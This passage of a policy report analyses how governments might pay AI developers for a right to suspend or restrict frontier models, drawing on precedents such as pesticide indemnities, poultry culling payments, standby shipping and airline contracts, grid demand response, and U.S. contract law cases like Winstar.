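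Liability is the motive for safety work that a contract could most easily remove by accident. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as opposing any weakening of liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even for companies that comply with AI legislation. Although Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is not enough on its own, a contract for the right to restrict should preserve it by leaving injured people free to sue. A developer that received both an exercise payment and immunity from lawsuits would have little reason to be careful except its reputation.

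Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If $500 billion of claims would bankrupt a developer, it has little more to fear from a trillion dollars of claims. Lawsuits therefore give developers less reason to guard against the worst dangers than the size of the harm would suggest.

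Reputation helps most with hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but it is plausible in an industry where a small number of researchers can choose among employers. The same competition can also work against safety. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

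Anthropic also has unusual legal obligations. It told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect a majority of the company's directors. These arrangements may keep some safety work going even if compensation is generous. But a government would probably offer the same contract to every developer, and the contract would weaken safety work most at companies with the weakest other reasons to be careful.

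### Paying for a pause that would have happened anyway

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pretraining was now due to start in January, and the main reasons for the delay were to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he said the decision was not prompted by a security incident or credible concern about one.

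Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved. Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a government payment. The company gave up development time without compensation, which is good evidence that developers also slow down for reasons other than fear of a suspension.

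Investors didn't punish it either. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, which may have moved the price. Investors may also have already known about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a similar disclosure in the prospectus before the shares began trading on 19 November, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress and affect its revenue.

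A government that had offered to pay for such delays would have paid Anthropic for something it was going to do anyway. The developers that accept payment most readily are the ones whose behaviour it changes least. Suppose there are five developers. Two already plan a six-week delay, one would agree to it for $80 million, and two would want $500 million. If the government offers each of them $100 million, three accept. It spends $300 million and gets one extra delay, from a company that would have accepted $80 million.

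Officials could try to exclude delays that a developer had already planned, but they would have to know its plans, which outsiders are bad at guessing. In late October Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, and about a month later Amodei announced the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Officials would need training schedules and computing records from before anyone mentioned payment. Once developers knew that the government paid for delays, they could schedule ambitious training runs to get paid for postponing them.

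The government would also have to decide what it was paying for. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The model suggests that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A government that wants time would therefore get more from a waiting period than from a postponed training run. But Anthropic's stated aims were better security and alignment, which these estimates don't measure.

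An exercise payment could also discourage voluntary pauses. A developer that finds a serious flaw and withdraws its model for 60 days loses $1.2 billion. If it expects to be ordered to withdraw the model anyway, and its contract covers half the loss, it could cut that loss to $600 million by leaving the model on until the order arrives. The contract could remove this incentive by paying the same amount for a voluntary withdrawal, provided the developer reported the flaw at once and an independent examiner confirmed that it met the trigger. Anthropic's delay would not have qualified for payment under such a clause because, by Amodei's account, no particular danger had prompted it.

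## What happened when governments paid for banned or destroyed products

No government has paid a developer for suspending a frontier model, so evidence about the effects of payment has to come from other products. The fullest American evidence concerns banned pesticides and poultry destroyed because of bird flu. Critics of the pesticide programme feared that payment would make manufacturers careless and that officials would hesitate to ban a product if the government had to pay for it. Researchers have measured very little of this, so most of the evidence is what legislators, campaigners and officials believed at the time. The dates of the pesticide bans don't fit those beliefs very well.

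### The pesticide indemnity of 1972

An American company can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. If the EPA later decides the product is too dangerous, it can cancel the registration, but the manufacturer can contest the decision and may keep selling in the meantime. If the danger is urgent, the EPA can also suspend the registration, which stops sales until the cancellation case is decided.

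Section 15 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 92-516* (1972) required the EPA to pay people who still owned stocks of a pesticide that it had suspended and then cancelled as an imminent hazard. Manufacturers, distributors and farmers all qualified. Each received what the stock had cost, up to its market value just before the suspension. A distributor that had bought 1,000 drums at $200 each would get $200,000 if they were worth $260 each at that point, but only $150,000 if they were worth $150 each. It would get nothing for the sales it had expected to make the following year.

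The law denied payment to owners who knew facts showing that the pesticide did not qualify for registration and kept producing it without promptly telling the EPA. In November 1971 Representative Bob Eckhardt had proposed a stricter exclusion, which would have refused payment to manufacturers that knew of the dangers or could have foreseen them. *EPA Liability II* (1971), a vote summary by the League of Conservation Voters, records that the House rejected his amendment by 168 votes to 203 after the Nixon administration lobbied against it. The League supported the amendment, predicting that the indemnity would discourage the EPA from acting and encourage manufacturers to "use now, test later".

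The difference between the two exclusions matters for AI. Under the 1972 rule, a manufacturer that hid a worrying test result lost its payment, but one that never ran the test kept it. Eckhardt's version would have denied payment to both, though officials would have had to decide what a company should have foreseen.

The 1972 law also gave officials two ways to pay less, and both left people exposed to the pesticide for longer. The EPA owed nothing if it cancelled a product without suspending it first, so it could avoid paying by using the slower procedure. It could also give owners time to use up their stocks, then compensate them only for what was left. A contract for restricting AI could create the same problem if the government owed money for an emergency suspension but not for a slower withdrawal, or if it could save money by letting existing customers keep using a dangerous model until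 their subscriptions ran out.

### Whose budget paid

The three most expensive cases began with the EPA's emergency suspensions of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979, the fumigant ethylene dibromide (EDB) in 1983 and the weedkiller dinoseb in 1986. Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, report that claims for the first two cases came to more than $30 million, and that officials expected dinoseb to cost up to $40 million more. Ferguson was general counsel of the pesticide manufacturers' association, and Gray was a senior attorney at the EPA.

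The EPA's pesticide programme had an operating budget of about $60 million a year, which also had to cover re-examining hundreds of old chemicals registered under weaker testing rules. According to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), the existing budget would provide $110–120 million for this work over nine years, or about $13 million a year. Paying the dinoseb claims from that money would have used up about three years of funding for the reviews.

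Most of the 2,4,5-T, silvex and EDB claims were eventually paid from other sources. The EPA also had to accept the banned products for disposal, which cost much more than the indemnities. Ferguson and Gray cite an estimate of more than $195 million for the three cases. Dinoseb alone left 3 to 5 million gallons to collect and store.

Owners could also wait a long time for their money. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cedar Chem. Corp. v. United States* (1989) summarises a Claims Court ruling on an agreement that required the EPA to process a dinoseb claim quickly. The court ruled in August 1989, nearly three years after dinoseb's suspension. The claimant went to court over how the EPA was handling its claim, even though the statute had specified since 1972 who would qualify and how to calculate the payment.

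### The 1988 changes

In 1987 Representative Mike Synar asked why taxpayers should reimburse pesticide producers for imminently hazardous products "when we do not do so for any other industry". Congress largely agreed the next year. Farmers and other end users kept an automatic right to payment, but the money now comes from the Judgment Fund, the Treasury fund that also pays takings judgments. The industry took over most disposal costs.

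Manufacturers lost their automatic payment. Under the current law, *Indemnities* in the U.S. Code, the EPA can pay them only if Congress has already appropriated money for that particular payment. The EPA must tell four congressional committees why it acted and what the payment would cost. Congress therefore decides after a ban whether to compensate manufacturers.

Whoever sold a distributor the product must now refund the purchase price, unless the seller gave written notice at the time of sale that it wouldn't. The government pays only if the seller gave no such notice and has become insolvent. Ferguson and Gray expected many sellers to promise refunds anyway, because buyers would insist on them.

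The one recent test began in August 2024, when the EPA issued an emergency suspension of DCPA, a weedkiller also sold as Dacthal, because of the risk to unborn babies. It cancelled the registrations in October. By then the manufacturer, AMVAC, had begun taking back unopened stock and refunding distributors, retailers and farmers. The EPA subtracts those refunds from any indemnity, which covers the product itself but not crops that farmers lost because they couldn't use it.

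A similar refund rule would help an AI customer that had paid for a year's access. If the government suspended the model after three months, the developer would refund the other nine. But a developer could avoid the rule by putting the written notice in its standard terms, and a refund would not restore the competitive ground that Legion LegalTech feared losing.

### Did the cost delay bans?

Several people in Congress thought indemnities could hinder the EPA's regulation of pesticides. Ferguson and Gray cite a 1987 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, *Soaring Subsidies for Banned Pesticides Stymie Safety Reviews*, to support the view that indemnities might discourage the EPA from regulating aggressively. Synar went further, telling a hearing that the diversion of money was "irrevocably compromising" the EPA's efforts to identify other unsafe pesticides and suspend them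 faster.

Synar was talking about the cost of disposing of EDB, however, and a government that deletes a model has no chemicals to store. He also complained that the bills left less money for reviewing other products, which is easy to believe given the size of the budget. But that doesn't show that officials left a dangerous pesticide on sale to avoid paying the indemnity. Neither Synar's remarks nor Ferguson and Gray's account names a suspension that the EPA abandoned or postponed for that reason.

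The dates offer little evidence that having to pay indemnities strongly deterred the EPA from issuing emergency suspensions. The agency issued all three of the expensive ones between 1979 and 1986, while the law still required it to pay manufacturers. Congress removed most of that burden in 1988, but the next emergency suspension after dinoseb, for DCPA, came almost 38 years later. If indemnities had been the main obstacle, more suspensions should have followed the reform. The comparison is crude, because companies also withdrew many old products once the EPA required new tests, and officials may have faced fewer emergencies.

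The prospect of paying for the stocks didn't stop the EPA from suspending the main uses of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex in 1979, on evidence that its critics considered weak. GAO (1980), a review by Congress's audit office, traces the suspension to a 1978 letter claiming that the weedkillers had caused eight women to miscarry, after which the EPA started an investigation. When Congress had the matter investigated, it was concerned that the EPA might have acted on too little evidence.

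Delays also had other causes. An early GAO audit criticised the EPA for being slow to act against other products with the same hazardous ingredients, and said manufacturers kept selling pesticides for all their labelled uses during long appeals. Tests for long-term harm could take up to four years. Five years after the indemnity reform, ACUS's *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a report for the federal advisory body on agency procedure, found that cancelling a pesticide still depended on some of the slowest procedures in the federal government. It recommended replacing formal hearings with a faster process to remove disincentives to cancellation.

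Paying for suspended pesticides probably did some harm by taking money from other reviews, and it may have made officials more reluctant to suspend products, but slow procedures look like the larger problem. The cost could matter more for AI. The 2,4,5-T, silvex and EDB claims together equalled about half a year's budget for the EPA's pesticide programme, whereas one $600 million exercise payment, as in the pricing example, would probably be many times the annual budget of any office that tests models. The money should therefore come from outside that office's budget, although a separate fund weakens the argument that payment makes officials consider the cost of their orders.

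### What pesticide manufacturers tested and reported

The League's prediction about careless manufacturers is hard to check because nobody has compared manufacturers that expected an indemnity with similar ones that did not. A 1984 report from the National Academy of Sciences found enough data for a complete hazard assessment of only 10 percent of the pesticides in use. The regulations of the time are a simpler explanation for the missing data than "use now, test later". Many of the products went on sale before 1972, under rules that required far fewer tests, and the EPA had no clear power to demand new data until 1978.

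The rule against paying manufacturers that concealed a danger also depended on reliable tests. In 1976 the EPA discovered widespread fraud at one of the main independent laboratories that tested pesticides for toxicity. A manufacturer that relied on falsified results might have been unaware of any problem and still have qualified for payment. An AI developer that relied on a poor outside evaluation would be in a similar position.

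There is better evidence that payment helped with a narrower kind of reporting. Until 1988, owners of a cancelled pesticide did not have to tell the EPA where it was. According to Ferguson and Gray, the agency used indemnity claims to find the stocks, because owners had to come forward to be paid. They don't say how much the agency found this way. The 1988 law instead required owners to notify the EPA, which costs the government less but depends on owners obeying it.

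The owners had little to lose by coming forward, because the ban had already made their stock almost worthless, but a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous capability still has a profitable model to lose. The closest AI equivalent would be a company holding a copy of a model that the government has already banned. But paying for each copy handed in would be a mistake, because anyone with the weights could make more copies for almost nothing.

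The same difference makes the pesticide formula hard to apply to a suspended model. Indemnities covered stored goods, and an AI developer has no comparable stock. If "cost" meant the cost of producing another copy, the developer would receive almost nothing. If it meant the cost of training, the government might owe hundreds of millions of dollars for a model that was about to become obsolete. The market-value cap would prevent the worst overpayment only if somebody could estimate what the model was worth.

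### Poultry destroyed because of bird flu

When highly pathogenic avian influenza reaches an American poultry farm, officials have the whole flock killed, and the US Department of Agriculture pays the owner for the birds. By the end of 2024, the department had spent about $1.25 billion on indemnities and related compensation in the outbreak that began in February 2022, and had paid more than 1,200 producers. By its count, the virus had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice.

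Those repeat infections were the main reason for changing the rules, which had relied largely on written biosecurity plans. Since 31 December 2024, an interim rule from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS, 2024) has required a previously infected commercial farm to pass a biosecurity audit before it restocks to stay eligible for payment. Auditors check how well the farm keeps the virus out, for example by controlling visitors and vehicles. A farm that doesn't correct the failings an auditor finds gets no payment if it is infected again in the same outbreak.

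APHIS also requires an audit before commercial farms in a buffer zone bring in new birds that they want covered. The buffer zone extends at least seven kilometres around the infected zone. A farmer who restocks inside an active infected zone gets no indemnity if the new flock falls ill within 14 days after officials lift the local controls. This applies even to careful farmers, because restocking there was a risk in itself.

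A clause modeled on the buffer zone could be useful for AI. When someone finds a jailbreak that works on one developer's model and may work on others, the government could require the other developers to test for it before covering their next releases. Outside the buffer zones, though, a poultry farm faces the new audit only after its first infection, and that weakness would matter more for AI. Taxpayers can afford to pay once for a careless farm's flock, but the first serious failure of a frontier model may do the most damage.

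Some of the 67 farms that suffered repeat infections were probably careless, but wild birds carry the virus, so a well-run farm beside a lake that attracts migrating ducks may be hit twice while a badly run farm elsewhere escapes. The count therefore doesn't show whether indemnities made farmers careless. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar farms facing different payment rules.

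Governments pay farmers nothing for birds that die before the farmer reports the illness, so a farmer who waits loses money every day. The virus can kill most of a chicken flock within days, which makes an infection difficult and expensive to hide. Dangerous AI capabilities are easier to hide, so a rule that worked well on farms might do little to get AI developers to report them.

The cost of compensation didn't visibly discourage officials, whose policy led to the deaths of more than 100 million birds by the end of 2024. The department drew on emergency transfers, so the veterinary service didn't have to cancel other work to pay for each flock. This funding made the programme quite different from the EPA's, but the poultry industry also wanted infected flocks killed quickly to protect healthy farms and exports. An AI developer's rivals might also welcome its suspension, but the developer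 would probably fight harder than a farmer whose birds were already dying.

The department has since made the programme more generous. In February 2025 it announced a plan worth up to $1 billion that offered free biosecurity assessments and paid up to 75 percent of the cost of fixing the worst problems they found. It also raised the payment for a laying hen from about $7 to about $17 after egg prices rose sharply. APHIS later reopened the comment period on the interim rule. The higher payments, the subsidies and the audits came within months of one another, so a later fall in repeat infections would not show which of them had worked.

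### Tris and the cost of waiting for Congress

In the early 1970s the US government required children's sleepwear to resist fire, and many manufacturers met the standard by treating the fabric with a chemical called Tris. After tests indicated that Tris caused cancer in animals, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned treated garments in April 1977. The ban left manufacturers and shops with large stocks of clothes they couldn't sell. The manufacturers had a sympathetic case because they had treated the fabric to comply with a federal standard, although the standard did not require Tris.

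No indemnity existed, so the companies asked Congress for one. Congress passed a relief bill in 1978, but President Carter refused to sign it, partly because he thought it would set a bad precedent for other safety rules. At the end of 1982, more than five years after the ban, Congress passed another law, which let the companies bring their claims to the Claims Court but did not itself award them any money.

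Some companies exported their stocks of the banned pyjamas until the commission stopped the exports in 1978. This is direct evidence that some owners will sell a banned product abroad when nobody compensates them for it. The case offers little evidence about how carefully companies chose Tris, because they did not expect compensation when they chose it, or about their willingness to report the danger, because government scientists publicised the test results. There is also no sign that the prospect of compensation affected the commission's decision, since no law required it to pay.

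A developer with a suspended model could likewise try to sell access abroad. Paying it would reduce the temptation, but an order covering exports would do more, because a model, unlike a garment, can be sold abroad and still kept at home. A developer could rarely use the Tris manufacturers' best argument, because it would have to show that the government had demanded the feature that made the model dangerous. That might happen if a defence agency commissioned a model to find software flaws and another agency then suspended it because that ability was dangerous.

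### Inventions that the government keeps secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the US government something closer to a standing right to restrict. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order normally lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

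Under the Act, an inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor applies first to the agency that asked for the order. If the two can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor therefore knows from the start that a right to compensation exists, as a developer would under a promised exercise payment, but the Act doesn't set the amount.

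About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, and few claims for compensation have succeeded. Many of the orders cover inventions that the government paid for, so their owners have little to claim. Private inventors have to prove how much they would have earned from something they were forbidden to sell or describe to customers. In *Constant v. United States*, the courts rejected an inventor's claim because he had not proved actual losses.

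A developer could produce sales records for a model already on sale, but like the inventor, it would have none if the government restricted the model before release. Agreeing on a daily rate in advance would solve this problem.

The Act provides little evidence about incentives. A secrecy order doesn't depend on whether the inventor was careless, so compensation has no obvious effect on how careful inventors are. Inventors who fear an order can avoid the system by not applying for a patent, but nobody can count the applications they never file. The promise of compensation hasn't stopped agencies from issuing orders, but they so rarely have to pay that this is weak evidence of how they would behave if they usually did.

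### Germany's nuclear power stations

In 2002 Germany gave each of its nuclear power stations a fixed amount of electricity that it could produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government extended the stations' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened a few months later, and in the summer of 2011 Germany cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

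Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of this in 2016. It ruled that the closures were not an expropriation, but that the state owed some compensation to companies that would be unable to use all the electricity allowances they had received in 2002, and to companies that had invested in their stations during the few months when they could reasonably rely on the extension. The government and the companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million.

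Most of the money was for the unused allowances. EnBW, E.ON and RWE received payments for investments they had made in reliance on the extension, though these were a small part of RWE's total. The settlement is therefore a precedent for compensating companies that trusted a policy, but the payments for this reliance were modest and covered a very short period. A developer could make a similar argument if the government had tested a model, cleared it for two years and then withdrawn the clearance because of an accident at another company. Its argument would be much weaker if officials had merely encouraged it to build, as they did with the fuel plant at Barnwell.

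A less well-known part of the dispute more closely resembles the June 2026 suspension. Within days of Fukushima, German authorities ordered the oldest reactors shut down for three months while the government reviewed their safety. RWE challenged the order for its Biblis reactors, and the courts found it unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not given the company a proper hearing. EnBW and E.ON complied without challenging their orders and later claimed damages of about €260 million and €380 million. Regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016 because the companies should have challenged the orders at the time. A developer that complies with a suspension to show goodwill could lose its claim in the same way, unless its contract preserves the right to payment.

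The prospect of paying compensation did not stop the German government from closing nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. It ordered the first shutdowns within days and agreed on compensation ten years later, so the officials who made the decision did not have to raise the money. The settlement also does not show how compensation affects companies' care or reporting, because the German operators had not caused the accident and the state closed their plants after reassessing a known risk. Suspensions of AI models will more often depend on what a particular developer did and what it chose to disclose.

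## Standby contracts and whether a government can bind itself

Pesticide makers and poultry farmers were paid after the government acted. In shipping, aviation and electricity, buyers pay in advance for emergency rights they rarely use, and some of these arrangements have run for decades. Several of their clauses could be reused in a contract for frontier models. The contract would also have to remain binding when the government changes, and American courts have often decided what happens when Congress breaks an earlier administration's promise.

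### Ships and aircraft on call

The Maritime Security Program pays the owners of up to 60 commercial ships to sail under the American flag and to carry military cargo when the Defense Department asks. The U.S. Code authorises $6,675,500 per ship for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, or about $18,300 a day, and lists increases as far ahead as 2040. In peacetime the ships compete for ordinary cargo. The federal Maritime Administration (MARAD 2022) calls the payment a retainer that partly offsets the higher cost of operating under the American flag. The price is therefore a poor guide to what the emergency right is worth on its own.

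If the Defense Department calls up a ship, the U.S. Code requires it to pay the owner at least the owner's commercial rates, on top of the retainer, until the ship can return to commercial service. The government owes nothing for lost business unless the contract or another law provides for it. But to keep its customers, the owner may hire a foreign ship as a temporary replacement, and that ship may carry government cargo normally reserved for American vessels.

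Nearly all of the ships also belong to a wider agreement under which the government can call for capacity in three stages. Carriers must commit 15 percent of their capacity at the first stage and 40 percent at the second. At the third, they must commit all the capacity of their ships in the security programme. As of 2022, according to MARAD, carriers had always volunteered enough capacity without a formal activation. They were earning market rates, but they also knew the government could require them to provide the capacity.

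Under the programme's regulations, set out in eCFR's *Maritime Security Program (MSP)* (2005), an owner who operates a ship as agreed for fewer than 320 days a year loses part of the retainer for each missing day. If an owner seriously breaches the agreement, the government gives notice and a chance to fix the breach before ending the agreement. To prevent double payment, the government pays no retainer for days when a ship is on an ordinary government charter.

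A shipowner can give up the retainer on 60 days' notice but remains bound by its flag and emergency commitments for the full term. Without that clause, owners could collect the money in quiet years and leave when war looked likely. A developer could do the same once it suspected that its model was dangerous, so a contract for frontier models should include a similar clause.

Airlines pledge aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet mainly in return for the chance to compete for the military's peacetime transport work, as the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains. A contract notice published by AFCEA, a defence industry association, gives a total face value of about $4 billion for the two years to September 2026, shared among all the airlines on the contract. Face value doesn't guarantee orders, and in its 2007 awards the Air Force's Air Mobility Command listed a guaranteed minimum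 separately from the estimated value.

To join the fleet's international segments, an airline must commit 40 percent of its suitable aircraft, with four crews for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation*. The military first activated the fleet in August 1990, before the Gulf War. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 17, 1990* reports that the airlines flew 5,460 missions at a cost of $1.4 billion. The military activated the fleet again for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the military can order an activation if too few airlines volunteer.

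A government could pay AI developers in the same way by buying only from companies that had sold it a right to restrict their models. It would not need a separate appropriation for premiums, but the value of the bargain would depend on federal spending on AI. The security programme's ships already have this problem, because they rely partly on reserved government cargo. In June 2026 the Maritime Administrator, Stephen Carmel, warned a House subcommittee that as this cargo declines, "the program becomes unstable", according to gCaptain's *Maritime Action Plan Takes Center Stage as Congress Reviews MARAD, FMC Budgets*.

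A large passenger airline with little interest in charter work can pledge its aircraft as part of a team and pass its share of the work to a partner for a fee. A developer that sells mostly to consumers would want a similar arrangement, or cash. Federal agencies that had come to depend on a developer's model would object to switching it off, a difficulty that doesn't arise with airlines.

### Getting paid to switch off

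An electricity customer with an interruptible contract is closer to a suspended developer than a ship or aircraft owner called up by the military is, because the customer is paid to stop rather than to provide transport. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays customers that promise to cut their use in an emergency. They earn the same price as power stations that promise to be available, $329.17 per megawatt per day for the year to May 2027. A data centre able to cut 100 megawatts would collect about $12 million for that year even if PJM never called on it.

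PJM made only minor use of this right between a cold spell in January 2014 and Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. During Elliott, customers cut their electricity use by much less than PJM had counted on, partly because many had already closed for Christmas. Many power stations also failed to run. PJM charged their owners about $1.8 billion in penalties, but a settlement later reduced the total by almost a third. Penalties are hard to collect when they threaten to bankrupt the companies that owe them, and a government that relied on a very large penalty to make a developer keep its side of a contract might also end up settling for less.

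Some sellers have collected money for reductions they never made. Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally generated much of its own electricity. New England's grid operator measured how much electricity the mill bought so that it could pay the mill for later reductions. During the measuring period, Rumford ran its generator less and bought more from the grid. It then went back to its normal generation and collected payment for the difference. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. Similarly, if a developer's payment depended on its recent sales, the developer could inflate them with heavy discounts, so the payment should depend on a full year of audited margin.

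A company called Ketchup Caddy went further and registered customers who had never agreed to cut their use. A grid operator in the Midwest paid it for capacity that didn't exist. The operator seldom needed such capacity, so real emergencies did little to expose the fraud. Federal regulators fined the company $25 million in 2024. A right to restrict a model could be just as worthless if the developer had never built the means to cut off particular users. An annual drill on a small share of traffic would reveal this at little cost.

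Computing companies in Texas have earned large sums by cutting their power use. In August 2023 Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, reported $31.7 million in electricity credits, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. Most of the credits came from selling back power that Riot had bought in advance, but about $7 million came from programmes that pay customers to be ready to cut their use.

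The state has since imposed a duty as well. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that use 75 megawatts or more, including most large data centres. Sites that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off when it is already ordering blackouts. The statute provides no payment for this. For earlier and milder shortages, it requires the operator to buy reductions competitively from large users that agree to cut back on at least a day's notice.

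A similar division might suit frontier models. Developers would have an unpaid duty to stop when the danger was plain and immediate, and the government would pay for precautionary restrictions on weaker evidence. This would save money, since the government wouldn't pay for restrictions it could impose for free. But blackouts are easy to recognise and rare. Texas's main grid operator has ordered them only four times since 1989. A developer and the government, by contrast, are likely to dispute whether a model presents a plain danger, and under this scheme the answer would also decide who bears the cost.

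### When a later Congress changes the law

A developer that signed a five-year contract would worry that Congress might cancel the payments in year three. Courts cannot stop Congress from doing so, but they can order the government to pay damages.

The main precedent comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators lacked the money to rescue hundreds of failing savings banks, so they persuaded healthier institutions to take them over. In return, the buyers could count "supervisory goodwill", roughly the amount by which the failed bank's debts exceeded its assets, towards their required capital. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. Many of the buyers suddenly had too little capital, and regulators seized some of them.

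In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts. The government argued that regulators could not bargain away Congress's power to change banking law. Justice Souter answered in the lead opinion that the contracts left Congress free to change the law but required the government to bear the cost if it did. A promise to pay a developer for a restriction has the same structure, because it determines who pays without limiting officials' freedom to act.

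Damages were still hard to calculate after *Winstar*. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions in the case, won $909 million at trial in 1999. The appeal court threw out that award, and Glendale eventually got about $381 million, some 15 years after Congress changed the law. With an agreed daily sum, a developer would not have to reconstruct its lost earnings.

In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to return $156 million that oil companies had paid in 1981 for leases off North Carolina. The leases gave the companies a chance to explore for oil, subject to existing law and certain later regulations. In 1990 Congress passed a statute that barred the Interior Department from approving exploration there for at least 13 months, and the leases did not make the companies subject to a new statute of this kind. To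 get their money back, the companies did not have to show that they would ever have found oil.

A refund would do little for an AI developer, because the government pays the developer for the right to restrict its models. The rule in *Mobil* that a serious breach releases the other party would be more useful. If Congress cancelled the payments, the developer could refuse further restrictions under the contract, though it would still have to obey any imposed by statute. It could also claim the payment for a suspension that had already happened, or the cost of equipment it had built for the purpose.

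The government also has a defence for public and general laws. It is usually not liable as a contractor when a law it passes for the whole country happens to prevent it from performing a contract. The defence failed in *Winstar*, where Souter pointed out that the 1989 law was largely aimed at the government's own bargains. A statute suspending every model above a certain capability would look much more general. The contract should therefore state that the government pays even if the restriction comes from a later general law.

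### Promising money before Congress provides it

An official who signed such a contract without permission from Congress could be breaking the law. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit the government to spending more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit it before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. A promise to cover whatever a developer loses has no upper limit, so it would break this rule even if a suspension were very unlikely.

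A cap makes the promise possible, but it can require the agency to set aside far more money than it expects to pay. If an agency promised each of five developers up to $300 million a year, it could owe $1.5 billion in a year. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of a full suspension each year, the agency's average cost would be $75 million a year. Without special authority, the agency would have to keep the whole $1.5 billion available, and most of it would go unspent in most years.

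The shipping programme avoids this problem by promising less. Its regulations bind the government to make payments only "to the extent of available appropriations". If Congress hasn't provided enough money by the 60th day of the fiscal year, the government ends the agreements it can't fund and releases the shipowners from their obligations under them. The owners may then move most kinds of ship to a foreign flag. This is fair to both sides, but a right to restrict AI models would be of little use in an emergency if it had lapsed during a budget dispute.

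The rate has also depended on how much Congress appropriates. In December 2024 Congress raised the authorised payment for fiscal year 2025 from $5.3 million to $6.5 million per ship. The Maritime Administration's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027* shows that the programme received $318 million for 2025, enough to pay only the old rate for each of 60 ships. It received the full $390 million for 2026. A developer offered a premium on these terms would be likely, but not certain, to receive it.

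Congress made a firmer promise in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents and spreads it across the industry. Reactor owners buy insurance and must also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The government indemnifies companies that run its nuclear facilities. The Act expressly permits officials to make these indemnity agreements before Congress appropriates the money and without regard to the Antideficiency Act. Contracts for frontier models would need similar permission in law.

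Price-Anderson, however, covers members of the public injured by an accident, not a reactor owner's lost electricity sales. Its industry fund could still be a useful model if Congress wanted developers to share the cost of each other's suspensions. The fund has never had to pay, because insurance alone covered about $71 million in claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

A statute can also create a debt without any contract. The Affordable Care Act provided that the government "shall pay" health insurers a share of their losses on new insurance markets for three years. Congress later barred the responsible agency from using its main funds for the payments. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the government still owed the money, more than $12 billion, and that the insurers could sue for it in the Court of Federal Claims. The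 Antideficiency Act was no defence because Congress itself had created the obligation.

A developer's chance of being paid would therefore depend heavily on the statute's wording. If the statute says the government "shall pay" the exercise payment, the developer can sue for it even if Congress provides no money. If it adds "subject to the availability of appropriations", as the shipping law does, the developer may get nothing.

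To make the promise dependable, Congress would have to name the official who may sign, authorise contracts lasting several years, and cap their combined amount. It would also have to appropriate the premiums for the full term at the start, or accept that developers will value them less. It could let officials promise the exercise payments in advance, as Price-Anderson does, and provide a permanent appropriation that becomes available when a payment falls due. Even with similar legislation, a British developer would have less protection, because Parliament can cancel an existing claim, as it did with Burmah Oil's.

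### A specimen contract

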